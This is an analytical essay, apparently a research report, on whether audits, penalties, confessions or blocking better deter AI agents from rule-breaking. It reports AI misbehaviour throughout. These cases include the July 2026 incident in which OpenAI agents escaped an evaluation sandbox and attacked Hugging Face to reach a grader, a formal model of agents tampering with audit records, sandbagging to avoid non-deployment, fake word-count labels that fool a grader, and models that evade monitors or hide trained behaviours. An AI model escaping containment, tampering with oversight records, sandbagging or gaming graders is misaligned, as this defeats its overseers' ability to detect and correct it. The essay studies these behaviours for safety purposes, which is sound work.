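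The measurement is also open to doubt because the researchers calculated the collusion grade from specialisation and market concentration, the same two things the program looked for. A firm that stayed just under the program's limits would appear reformed even if it was still avoiding competition, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming. Profits fell by about 16% compared with the market without rules, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show whether firms competed more.

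The experiment also compared penalties with a prohibition, not with blocking. To block collusion, a market operator could have rejected any production plan that concentrated too heavily on one product. That might have prevented more collusion than the fines did, but it would also have stopped some honest firms, since even the independent competitors in the example make far more of their cheap product. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a rule needs enforcement, but not that punishing violations is better than preventing them.

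### A trader whose claims may be checked

The firms in that market never had to declare anything. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested a scheme with both declarations and random audits. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed deals, and another played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader attached a short explanation and checkable claims, such as whether the deal was meant to reduce an existing risk or to speculate, and whether it stayed within the risk limit. The manager audited the claims against the true figures with a set probability. The trader gained from an approval and lost if an audit exposed a violation.

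About half of the deals were borderline, only just within the limits. When the trader submitted these deals without claims, the manager approved about 9% of them if it audited no deals and none if it audited every deal. With claims attached, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. The next table gives the combined payoff of trader and manager per borderline deal.

| Audit rate | With claims | Without claims |
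|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 1.54 | −0.07 |

Fewer than 1% of approvals in this test were bad, meaning that the deal broke a limit.

Declarations clearly helped honest traders here, but partly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. The manager's rules required it to reject a borderline deal without claims, even though all the borderline deals were acceptable. The payoff was at least as high without audits as with them, because each audit cost something and there was little for it to improve.

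Bańka and Chudziak nevertheless attribute much of the trader's good behaviour to the threat of an audit. Their own deterrence condition makes it possible to test this. If a false claim costs no more to write than a true one, it is the familiar condition for a liar who forfeits the gain, with V for the gain from a bad approval and L for the loss when caught:

p(V + L) ≥ V.

The detection probability p cannot exceed the audit rate, which was 30% when the researchers varied the stakes.

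| Case | V | L | Detection probability needed | Can 30% audits reach it? | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | No | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | No | 0.4% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | Yes, if audits catch two thirds of lies | 0.0% |

In the baseline and high-temptation cases, the penalty was too small to deter a calculating trader from lying, yet bad approvals were almost as rare there as under strict punishment. This makes it hard to attribute the low rate of bad approvals to the penalty.

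The approval rule may explain much of it. Even without an audit, the manager read the claims and could reject a deal that the trader declared to be over the limit. The audit results suggest that the trader declared most breaches truthfully and the manager rejected those deals. About a fifth of audits failed in the baseline case, but an audit could fail because a claim was false or because it showed a breach. If a fifth of the unaudited deals had contained hidden breaches, far more than 1% of approvals would have been bad.

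The trader may have been truthful because GPT-4.1's training makes it report figures accurately by default, whatever a prompt offers it for lying. Each deal was also a separate episode, so the trader never made a decision after being penalized.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers let the manager check one claim per audit instead of all four. Bad approvals stayed low, at 0.6% compared with 1.0% under full audits. They interpret this as deterrence, in which the prospect of a spot check keeps the whole declaration accurate. But none of these spot checks found anything wrong, so no trader in that test paid a penalty.

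It is odd that none of the roughly 300 audits that checked one claim at random failed. Full audits failed 26% of the time, so these should have failed at least a quarter as often, or about 20 times. Perhaps some faults only appear when an auditor compares two claims. Bańka and Chudziak also write that deception was more common without audits when the temptation was high, but they give no figures.

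### Penalties that change the model

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, by Agarwal and colleagues at Princeton, applies the penalty during training, which changes the model to make the penalised behaviour less likely. The model does not have to fear the penalty, know about it or remember it.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, a small programming model with 7 billion parameters, in two roles. The solver receives a programming problem and either writes a program or declines. Submitting a program amounts to declaring that it works. The auditor reads the program and either writes a test that it predicts the program will fail or lets the program pass. Software then runs the program on known tests to check whether it is correct.

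The researchers scored each outcome by how much a human overseer would value it. A correct program that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a faulty program that it catches scores 0.5, and a refusal to answer scores 0.1. Wrongly challenging a correct program scores −0.3, and missing a faulty one scores −1. The training rewards are separate from these scores because rewarding exactly what the overseer wants may not produce it. For example, a heavy penalty on the solver can weaken the auditor's reason to check, as in the paradox of penalties.

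Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the rewards change as the models changed. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller measured the results on separate problems and chose one of eight reward schemes for the next round, favouring those that had recently worked well. The share of the solver's answers that were faulty programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed or when the solver trained without an auditor.

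The solver gave fewer faulty programs partly because it declined more often. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it gave a faulty program 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with an auditor and a fixed reward for correct answers. But it declined so many problems that it solved fewer overall, and by the overseer's values it did worse than the original, untrained model. The hospital staff who avoided records they needed reacted similarly to the access log. In another test, without an auditor, a reward for declining taught the solver to decline almost everything.

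These results come from a single training run of each method, so some of the differences could be chance. Programming also suits this approach unusually well, because the software could check whether every program passed the tests. A developer who wants to penalise false reports about research or customer service would often be unable to check every report, and would have to train on the lies it found.

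### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as operating under reduced safeguards and acting against the goals of their assigned tasks.

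METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They could reconstruct much of what the agents did and why because transcripts of the agents' work had survived.

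A record existed, but it did not keep some 700 agents from attacking, and no one used it in time. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, a week after activity on the board had wound down. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. During the July attack, however, the chance of anyone detecting and stopping the agents was close to zero.

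The agents' reasons matter for deterrence too. Many had tasks they could not complete. Graber, drawing on OpenAI's figures, reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 of 898 that no model had ever solved. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work, but they expected the grader to check how they had got them. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about the grader or access to it. The grader OpenAI was using did not check how answers were produced, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

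(Words such as "expected" describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning and messages. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of the year's AI incidents, use such words in the same way and make no claim about mental states.)

An agent with an impossible task is close to judgment-proof, because if it expects to score zero by honest work, a penalty that reduces its score to zero leaves it no worse off. Agents with solvable tasks had more to lose by cheating, and a small fraction of agents did stay focused on their own tasks.

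The incident does not settle whether agents can be deterred, because nobody knows how likely the agents thought OpenAI was to catch them, or what they expected to happen if it did. They may have had no penalty to fear beyond an early shutdown. The incident does show that keeping a record is not enough if nobody reads it until the following week.

### When an expected audit leads to tampering

Graber's model may explain why the agents attacked instead of giving up on cheating. It is a mean-field game, in which each member of a large population responds to the group as a whole and not to particular others. The main idea is easier to see with a single agent that cares only about its own score.

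The agent has an answer it obtained by cheating, and thinks there is a probability π that the grader will check where it came from. If it does nothing, it passes with probability 1 − π. If it attacks, it may manage to alter the evidence and make a pass certain, which raises its chance by π. But it may also be caught and shut down first, and lose the chance of 1 − π that it already had. Let ψ be the rate at which an attacker succeeds in altering the evidence, and η the rate at which it expects to be caught. Attacking is worthwhile if

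πψ > (1 − π)η, or equivalently π > η / (ψ + η).

With ψ = 1 and an expected rate of being caught of η = 0.5, the agent attacks once it thinks the chance of an audit is above one third. If η is 4, the threshold rises to four fifths. If the agent cannot alter the evidence (ψ = 0), attacking never pays, provided that it sees some risk of being caught and is not certain of an audit.

The ordinary deterrence condition assumes that the auditor sees the true record, so a likelier audit always makes lying less attractive. An agent with broad access to computer systems may be able to keep the auditor from seeing that record. In Graber's model, a likelier audit gives the agent more reason to tamper with the record, because altered evidence is useful only to an agent that expects an audit. The staff at PIP had the same motive when they hid the industrial silicone before the certifier's visits.

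OpenAI could have removed the motive by announcing that the grader would not check, but then an agent could cheat freely and the evaluation would be worthless. Graber prefers to keep the record where agents cannot reach it. A developer can also plant decoy data that no legitimate task requires and that triggers an alarm when used, which makes an attack seem riskier to the attacker.

Perceived risk can fall again, though, if agents watch others attack for days without consequence. Graber therefore argues that deterrence erodes unless detection is sometimes real and visible. In the example, if the expected rate of being caught fell from 4 to 0.5, the threshold would drop from 80% to one third, and many more agents might attack. Lukyanov found that audit silence has a similar effect on firms. But Graber's formal model holds perceived risk constant, so the erosion is a reasonable conjecture,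 not a result of the model.

The model also cannot generate the timing of the discoveries that made the attack easier, because a few coordinating agents made them, so Graber enters it by hand. Nobody measured the agents' perceived risk, so other explanations could fit the same record.

OpenAI's announced response relies mostly on prevention and detection. According to its technical report, the company plans tighter network and access controls, stricter confinement of running agents, better alerts and more monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It also plans more alignment training, the only one of these measures that could apply something like a penalty to the agents themselves.

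### Whether anyone can punish a program

In 2025, the legal scholar Noam Kolt set out a basic objection to penalties for AI agents. An agent owns nothing that a court could take, its operator can copy it, and it may remember nothing from one task to the next. A fine in the simulated market was only a number in a prompt, and deleting one of the 1,200 agents would have had little effect on the model behind them. On this view, it is a mistake to think an agent can be deterred as a person can.

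Supporters of penalties can answer that training overcomes two of these problems. Training works without the model having to remember penalties, and any change to the model carries over to every copy made afterwards, so copying becomes an advantage. The solver that Agarwal and colleagues trained submitted fewer faulty programs without having to recall any punishment.

Training can only penalise the lies that the developer finds. If an agent makes 100 false reports in training and checks expose the 60 crudest, the other 40 pass as honest work and earn a reward. Training may therefore teach the agent to lie more subtly. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. Developers are also experimenting with training models to admit their violations.

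An operator can instead restrict an agent's access. Suspension works even on an agent that is indifferent to it, because a suspended agent cannot act. This is still a form of blocking, applied after a first offence. Like closing a user's account, it fails if the same model can return under a new name.

The usual answer is still to penalise whoever the agent acts for. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the agents in the 2026 incidents as deviant but not criminal, and assign responsibility for prevention to developers, evaluation partners, operators and platforms. These parties have money and reputations to lose, and they can change how an agent works.

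Suppose that a company's agents file 10,000 reports a month and 1% are false. A customer audits 2% of the reports, recognises 80% of the false ones it audits and charges $500 for each. The company can expect to pay 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $800 a month. It would buy a better agent, or check the reports itself, only if this cost less than the penalties it avoided. If the customer audited 20% of reports, the expected penalty would be $8,000 a month and far more precautions would be worth paying for, whether or not the agent understood the audits and penalties.

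Penalising the operator has limits too. An operator may not know how to make its agents honest, particularly if another company developed the model. In July, OpenAI was both developer and operator and had strong reasons to avoid an attack on another company, but it still did not notice the attack in time.

Developers can also reduce what an agent gains by cheating. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply an idea from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that people find their own routes to a goal when the permitted ones are closed. Their remedy includes setting feasible goals and giving agents a permitted way to stop. Suppose that a passing answer scores 1, a detected cheat scores 0, and an honest report that the task is impossible scores c. A cheater can expect 1 − p, so honesty is at least as good if

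c ≥ 1 − p.

Many tests give no credit for honestly reporting failure, so an agent can expect to gain by cheating unless detection is certain. If audits catch 30% of cheats, an honest report of failure would need a credit of 0.7 to remove that gain. That is a lot of credit for not solving a problem, and an agent might start to call difficult tasks impossible, as the solver did when declining became too attractive. If audits catch 90% of cheats, a credit of 0.1 is enough and this danger is much smaller.

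Researchers could test whether deterrence works on a given agent much more easily than they can test whether it works on people. They could give the agent the same task thousands of times, vary only the audit rate and penalty stated in its instructions, and compare its report with the log each time. If false reports fell steadily as the stated risk rose, that would be evidence of deterrence. If they were equally rare at every audit rate, as bad approvals were in the trading experiment, the agent would be honest for some other reason, and cutting the audits would probably not make it lie more. The agent might recognise that it was being tested, though, so researchers would also need to compare its reports with logs from ordinary work.

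## Training a model to report its own rule-breaking

Training can penalise only the violations a developer finds. OpenAI has tested a method for learning about the others, which it calls confessions. The model answers a request as usual, then writes a second report on whether its answer followed the instructions. OpenAI rewards this report only for honesty, meaning it matches what the model did, and nothing the model admits lowers the reward for the answer.

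### A second report with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial of the method on a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, an automated message prompts it for a report. The model lists every instruction, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed, and assesses whether it followed each one. It also notes anything ambiguous or uncertain. A separate model, the judge, scores the report for completeness and accuracy.

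In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. The labels could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its report, the model listed the word counts among its instructions and said the letter had not met them. Under OpenAI's scheme, the model earns a separate reward for this admission and keeps any reward it got for the letter because of the false labels.

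OpenAI also keeps the two kinds of training separate. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the company trained confessions 25% of the time. In those cases the model still did the task, but only its confession counted toward training.

The judge does not know in advance which answers broke the rules. If OpenAI already knew, it could penalise those answers directly and would hardly need a confession. The judge therefore has to decide whether the evidence in the report is convincing, and a model might learn to write convincing denials instead of confessing.

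### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on twelve sets of tasks, many of them designed to provoke misbehaviour. Some invited it to make up facts, and one asked for a program that had to run in an impossibly short time. In eleven of the twelve sets, the model confessed at least half the times it misbehaved, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI. *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior*, published by Particle.news, reports an average confession rate of 74.3%.

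OpenAI's announcement instead emphasises a false-negative rate of 4.4%, meaning that the model broke a rule and did not confess in 4.4% of all runs. The share of violations that it failed to confess was higher, at roughly a quarter on average. For example, if the model broke a rule in 170 of 1,000 runs and confessed in 126 of them, the other 44 would be 4.4% of the runs but 26% of the violations. (The 170 is only illustrative, because the rate of misbehaviour varied between tests.)

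The model also confessed to things it had not done. DeepLearning.AI's summary gives these averages for five tests of hallucination:

| | Report admits a hallucination | Report does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer contained none | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to about 95%, and the summary has no explanation for the rest. Among the cases it lists, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations, much higher than its average confession rate across all tests. But it also falsely confessed to hallucinating after about a fifth of the answers that contained no hallucinations. A false confession harms a model less than a wrongful penalty harms a taxpayer, though someone may still have to investigate the confession.

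### Why an admission can earn more than a denial

OpenAI also tested whether the model would learn to deceive a poor judge. It used a weaker model to grade both the answers and the reports on tasks with word-count rules like the chef's letter. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with false labels, so the judge missed more and more violations in the answers. But the reports, graded by the same judge, became more accurate, until the model confessed to almost every violation. The reports were also accurate when the model had followed the rules, so it had not simply learned to confess every time.

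Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with a programming task. Suppose that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the trick. When the report is due, the model can deny the trick, which may again fool the judge half the time, or admit it and point to the line of code that does it. Training favours the admission if

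h > d,

where h is the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. Writing a correct program may be very hard, but pointing out a deliberate trick is usually easy. The judge also has only one claim to verify, instead of having to search the whole program for faults.

This condition contains no penalty, but it requires a judge that can recognise a true admission. Admissions about word counts are unusually easy to verify because anyone can check the text. When a violation depends on why the model did something, h may be much lower.

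Barak and colleagues found a possible example in a follow-up published in January 2026. They compared reports before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of confession training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to report that it had failed to follow an instruction and less likely to report that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved.

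The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the model learned that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it was less likely to confess fully than before. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these borderline cases, but the motive distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary error. The government lawyer Rudy Renfer similarly admitted that his brief contained errors long before he admitted how they got there.

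### What a violator should pay for reporting

Economists have asked how much leniency an enforcer should offer to someone who reports their own violation. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard model of deterrence. With the earlier penalty of 1,250 and a detection probability of 0.08, a violator who stays silent expects to lose 0.08 × 1,250 = 100. If r is the penalty for reporting, a violator who keeps the gain either way does better by reporting whenever

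r < pS = 100.

An enforcer who sets the reporting fine r at 99 therefore gets violators to report and loses almost no deterrence. Someone who would gain 80 from the violation still refrains, and someone who would gain 150 still commits it but now reports it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) make the same argument in *Public Enforcement of Law*, using a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection. In their example, a reporting fine of $95 or even $99 is low enough to get violators to report.

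Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. First, the enforcer saves money because it does not have to detect people who report themselves. If 2,000 of 10,000 declarers report a violation, auditing one in ten of the rest takes 800 audits instead of 1,000, and those who stay silent are as likely to be audited as before. Second, violators exchange a small chance of a large penalty for the certainty of a small one, which many people prefer.

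The calculation changes if reporting means giving back the gain. Suppose a violation is worth 200, and a violator who is caught loses that gain on top of the 1,250 penalty. Staying silent is then worth 200 − 0.08 × (200 + 1,250) = 84 on average. Reporting is worth nothing even if the penalty for it is zero, so this violator would have to receive at least 84 to come forward. OpenAI's model, by contrast, keeps the reward for its answer when it reports a violation. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where someone can turn themselves in, collect a reward and still keep the proceeds.

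Confession training goes further than Kaplow and Shavell's scheme because it sets no charge for reporting a violation and rewards an accurate report. A developer most needs confessions for violations it would seldom find otherwise, and for those violations the highest workable charge is tiny. If the detection probability is 0.001, a penalty of 1,250 allows a charge of at most 1.25. If the charge is zero, the developer does not need to know the probability.

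The drawback is that confessions do not deter rule-breaking. If a tax authority let people who admitted evasion keep the money without penalty, it would encourage everyone to evade tax and then report it. In OpenAI's method, the reward for the report never influences the reward for the answer, so training does not favour breaking a rule just to have something easy to confess. The ordinary grader can still penalise the violations it detects.

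### When penalties remove the evidence

If the developer did lower an answer's reward whenever the model confessed that the answer broke a rule, training could make violations rarer, but it could also make confessions rarer, since concealed violations would keep their reward. According to ML Safety Newsletter, such training selects both for AIs that behave well and for AIs that misbehave and lie about it.

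The same problem arises with the reasoning that models write out as they work. When developers penalise this reasoning, it can become harder to monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) credits Baker and colleagues (2025) with identifying this difficulty. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare the problem to what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the risk of punishment by offending more carefully instead of stopping.

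Developers can also deliberately train a model not to admit its behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models were then trained not to confess, and they confessed less often when given prompts they had not seen in training. The behaviours were meant to remain, because the benchmark tests whether auditors can find them. The result shows that a developer can suppress admissions without removing the conduct. It does not show how often ordinary penalties have this effect, because the training targeted confessions directly.

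Even training that does not score honesty can accidentally penalise admissions of failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained small models on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression reaching a target from four given numbers. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle. Their method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and makes the text of the worse attempts less likely. Admissions normally appear in failed attempts, so training makes them less likely too. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, exempting the admission from this penalty raised the share of failures that models admitted by an average of 19 percentage points. This is direct, though small-scale, evidence for giving the report a separate reward.

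Without such a reward, how often a trained model admits its failures depends heavily on chance. Feng and colleagues repeated the same training 20 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In six runs that differed only in how the computer grouped and rounded its calculations, that share ranged from 19% to 85%. On average, training reduced the share of failures admitted only slightly, from 68% to 63%.

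An explicit rule made behaviour much more consistent. When nothing in the prompt determined whether a model should say "Thanks for the question", it used the phrase anywhere from never to 90% of the time, depending on the run. After the researchers trained models to use it only when a particular marker was present, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Feng and colleagues also made the admissions of failure more stable by discouraging the model from drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers. This made the smallest models worse at the puzzles and a larger one slightly better.

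Most of these models were far smaller than GPT-5, though admissions also varied widely in a test at 32 billion parameters. A developer should therefore measure the confession rate again after each round of training, even if the model does its tasks as well as before.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI does not attribute the change to penalties. Astra may have less to reveal, since it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if those flags depend partly on the written reasoning,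 less incriminating reasoning would also produce fewer of them.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. Confessions are an obvious candidate because they worked even when GPT-5 Thinking wrote no reasoning before its answer. But the newest public results on confessions appear to be from January 2026, so it is unclear how well they would work on Astra.

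Rewarding the report and the answer separately also does not make them fully independent, because the same model produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training for honest reports could in theory make the answers worse. It proposes training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches on only for the report, so that this training cannot change how the model answers.

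### What the reports miss

A model cannot report an error it does not recognise. OpenAI says almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not notice its mistake. Rewarding reports can do little about these cases. The judge has no answer key, so it may accept a confident but mistaken report.

The confession's fixed format also limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer honestly about the rules it lists but omit a problem nobody thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning can reveal more in such cases. When they gave an automated monitor the confession instead of the reasoning, the monitor often did worse, although in some tests the confession improved detection. Some of those tests checked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not a violation and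 which the confession was not designed to cover.

General questions about a model's character are even less useful than questions about a particular answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and asked what they would do. Their answers barely correlated with their behaviour (+0.04), and they understated how often they behaved harmfully. Asking about AI assistants in general instead removed most of this understatement. A developer should therefore ask what the model did in a specific task, where the developer can check the reply against a log.

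A model's confession also needs checking. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two versions of Qwen did so on at most 2.5%. Some of these confessions may have been partly true, since one of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary language models sometimes do. But an investigator who treated every confession as proof would accuse Llama of these traits far more often than Qwen, though neither was trained to have them.

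Logs, test results and human review provide more independent evidence of whether a model's report is accurate than a second model's agreement does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that agreement between a model's description of itself and another model's rating does not show that either matches human judgment.

Even imperfect confessions can help an auditor choose which tasks to review. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks and breaks a rule in 100 of them. It confesses to 74 of the violations and falsely confesses after 5% of the other 9,900 tasks, or 495 times. A reviewer who reads all 569 confessions finds 74 violations, whereas 569 tasks chosen at random would contain about six. If the false-confession rate were 20%, as in the hallucination tests, the reviewer would have to read 2,054 confessions to find the same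 74.

The other 26 violations are among the tasks with no confession. Only an audit of those tasks can show how many violations the agent conceals, and a random sample of 1,000 tasks would contain about three. Without such audits, a fall in confessions could mean better behaviour or worse reporting.

Confessions also come after the answer, so they cannot prevent the violation they describe, though they might limit the damage. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, honest reports at the end of each task could have alerted OpenAI sooner if a person or program had read them. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* contrasts confessions with inoculation prompting, a preventive method in which Anthropic explicitly allows a model to cheat during training so that learning to cheat there does not lead to malicious behaviour elsewhere.

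A developer can act on a confession without penalising the answer that prompted it. After reading the report on the chef's letter, for example, OpenAI could replace the weak judge with a program that counts words. Later training would then no longer reward false labels, whether or not the model confessed to them.

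## When audits and penalties do better than blocking

A tax authority, a hospital and an AI company can all either check people afterwards or stop them in advance, but they work under very different conditions. The table compares the three cases. An independent record is evidence not written by the declarer, and the last column covers changes in behaviour, not the number of violations found.

| Case | Declarer | Independent record | Share checked | Sanction | Who can escape it | Is the harm reversible? | Was an effect on behaviour measured? |
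|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review (ICML) | Reviewer | Phrases planted in the paper | All papers | Rejection of the reviewer's own paper | Reviewers who delete the phrases | Mostly, by deleting the review | No, for want of a comparison group |
| Tax returns | Taxpayer | Reports from employers and banks, for some income | A small share | Tax due plus a penalty | People paid in cash | Largely, by repayment | Yes: UK audits raised reported tax for five years |
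| Hospital records | Doctor or nurse | Access log and treatment-team lists | Very few ordinary lookups | Warning or dismissal | Staff who borrow a colleague's login | No | Yes, on repeat offences: 2% after an email, 40% without |
| Court filings | Lawyer or litigant | Legal databases | Unknown; depends on opponents and judges | Often a reprimand or a modest fine | People without a lawyer, whom courts seldom fine | Usually, if someone notices before the ruling | No; recorded cases kept rising |
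| Hiring tools (EU) | Provider | Little outside the company's own files | Not yet known | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Providers that can plead honest error | Only partly | No; the duties start in December 2027 |
| Dual-use requests | User or firm | Identity documents and public registers | Unpublished | Loss of access, sometimes damages | Shell companies and foreign hackers | Varies, from restorable data to a spreading pathogen | No published figures |
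| AI agents | Agent, in some experiments | Logs, market data and program tests | None to all, as the researchers chose | Simulated fines or lower training rewards | Agents that can alter the record | Yes, in simulations | Yes, though advice in the notices may explain part of it |
| Confessions | AI model | The answer, which a judge model reads | A quarter of training cases | None; an honest report earns a reward | Models that do not notice their errors | Depends on the task | On reporting, not on rule-breaking |

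The clearest effects on people come from tax and hospitals, where the enforcer knew who the declarer was and had evidence the declarer did not control. Large penalties do not explain the pattern. The hospital's email carried no penalty, and nobody has yet paid an EU fine for a false classification, though the EU's fines are the largest in the table. But eight hand-picked cases can't show which feature mattered. Tax authorities and hospitals also keep records of the same people over time, so effects there are easier to measure as well as to produce.

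### Four considerations from the economics of accidents

Economists describe this as a choice between safety regulation, which prescribes precautions beforehand, and liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors in that choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether the wrongdoer might never face a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

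The case for liability is stronger when the people who take the risk understand it better than the authority does, because they can then choose their own precautions. With a dual-use request, the user knows the purpose, but the provider may have a much better idea of how dangerous the answer is.

Liability, like a fine, deters too little when the wrongdoer could not pay in full. Suppose a firm with assets of $1 million has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage, and a precaution costing $50,000 would remove the risk. The precaution saves society $1 million on average, but it saves the firm only $10,000, since the firm cannot lose more than it owns. A regulator that required the precaution would not need to consider the firm's assets.

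The chance of escaping a lawsuit matters for a similar reason. Victims may not know who harmed them, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a large group may suffer harms that are each too small to justify a lawsuit. Audits of declarations do better than lawsuits in these cases because they don't depend on a victim suing. An inspector who uploads invented CVs can find out that a hiring tool ranks people, even if rejected applicants have never heard of the tool and so cannot sue its provider.

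Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts only handle the cases that go wrong. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give the example of cutting down a tree in one's yard, where the threat of a lawsuit makes people careful at much less cost than a permit system would. For air pollution, they consider rules cheaper than leaving every injured person to sue. AI filters complicate this comparison because software can examine every request at very little cost, whereas a human auditor has to be paid, so a filter's main drawback is its mistakes.

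In the working-paper version of his article, Shavell (1983) concluded that society should directly constrain many of the activities it already regulates heavily, especially those that seriously endanger health or the environment. Helping someone make a pathogen seems to be one of these activities, since the harm could be greater than anyone could pay for and investigators might never trace it to its source. Audits are better suited to an accredited security firm that tests its clients' servers.

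### A break-even point for blocking

This example compares the filter's mistakes with the harm that audits fail to prevent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful and causes a loss of H if it succeeds. Each legitimate request is worth 10 to the user. A filter stops 90% of harmful requests but also blocks 2% of legitimate ones. Audits deter 60% of harmful requests and cost an average of 0.05 per request, including requests that nobody checks.

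The expected cost per request is then

filter: 0.999 × 0.02 × 10 + 0.001 × 0.1 × H ≈ 0.20 + 0.0001H

audits: 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.4 × H = 0.05 + 0.0004H.

Audits and the filter cost the same when 0.0003H = 0.15, which gives H = 500. If a harmful request does damage of 100, audits cost 0.09 per request and the filter costs 0.21. If it does damage of 2,000, audits cost 0.85 and the filter costs 0.40. Doing nothing costs 0.001H, so audits are better than doing nothing only when H is above about 83.

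More generally, let b be the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks, v the value of a legitimate request, k the audit cost per request, m the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter stops and d the share that audits deter. As long as harmful requests are rare and s is greater than d, the break-even harm is approximately

H* = (bv − k) / (m(s − d)).

The next table changes one number at a time.

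| Change | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Filter blocks 5% of legitimate requests | 1,500 |
| Filter blocks 1% of legitimate requests | 167 |
| Filter blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests | 0: audits are never cheaper |
| Filter stops 99% of harmful requests | 385 |
| Audits deter 30% of harmful requests | 250 |
| Audits deter 80% of harmful requests | 1,500 |
| Audits deter 90% of harmful requests | None: audits are always cheaper |
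| 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful | 5,000 |

The result depends heavily on the number of wrongful blocks. Cutting them by 60%, a reduction like the one Anthropic reported for its newer security filters, would lower the break-even point from 500 to 100. The case for audits gets weaker as filters improve, unless audits improve too. Better deterrence helps most when it is already close to the filter's success rate. Raising deterrence from 30% to 60% doubles the break-even point, and raising it from 60% to 80% triples it.

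The 60% is the least certain number, because nobody has measured how much the threat of an audit reduces harmful requests to language models. The hospital email reduced repeat offences by far more than 60%, but the hospital employed everyone who received it. Among anonymous users, the figure could be close to zero.

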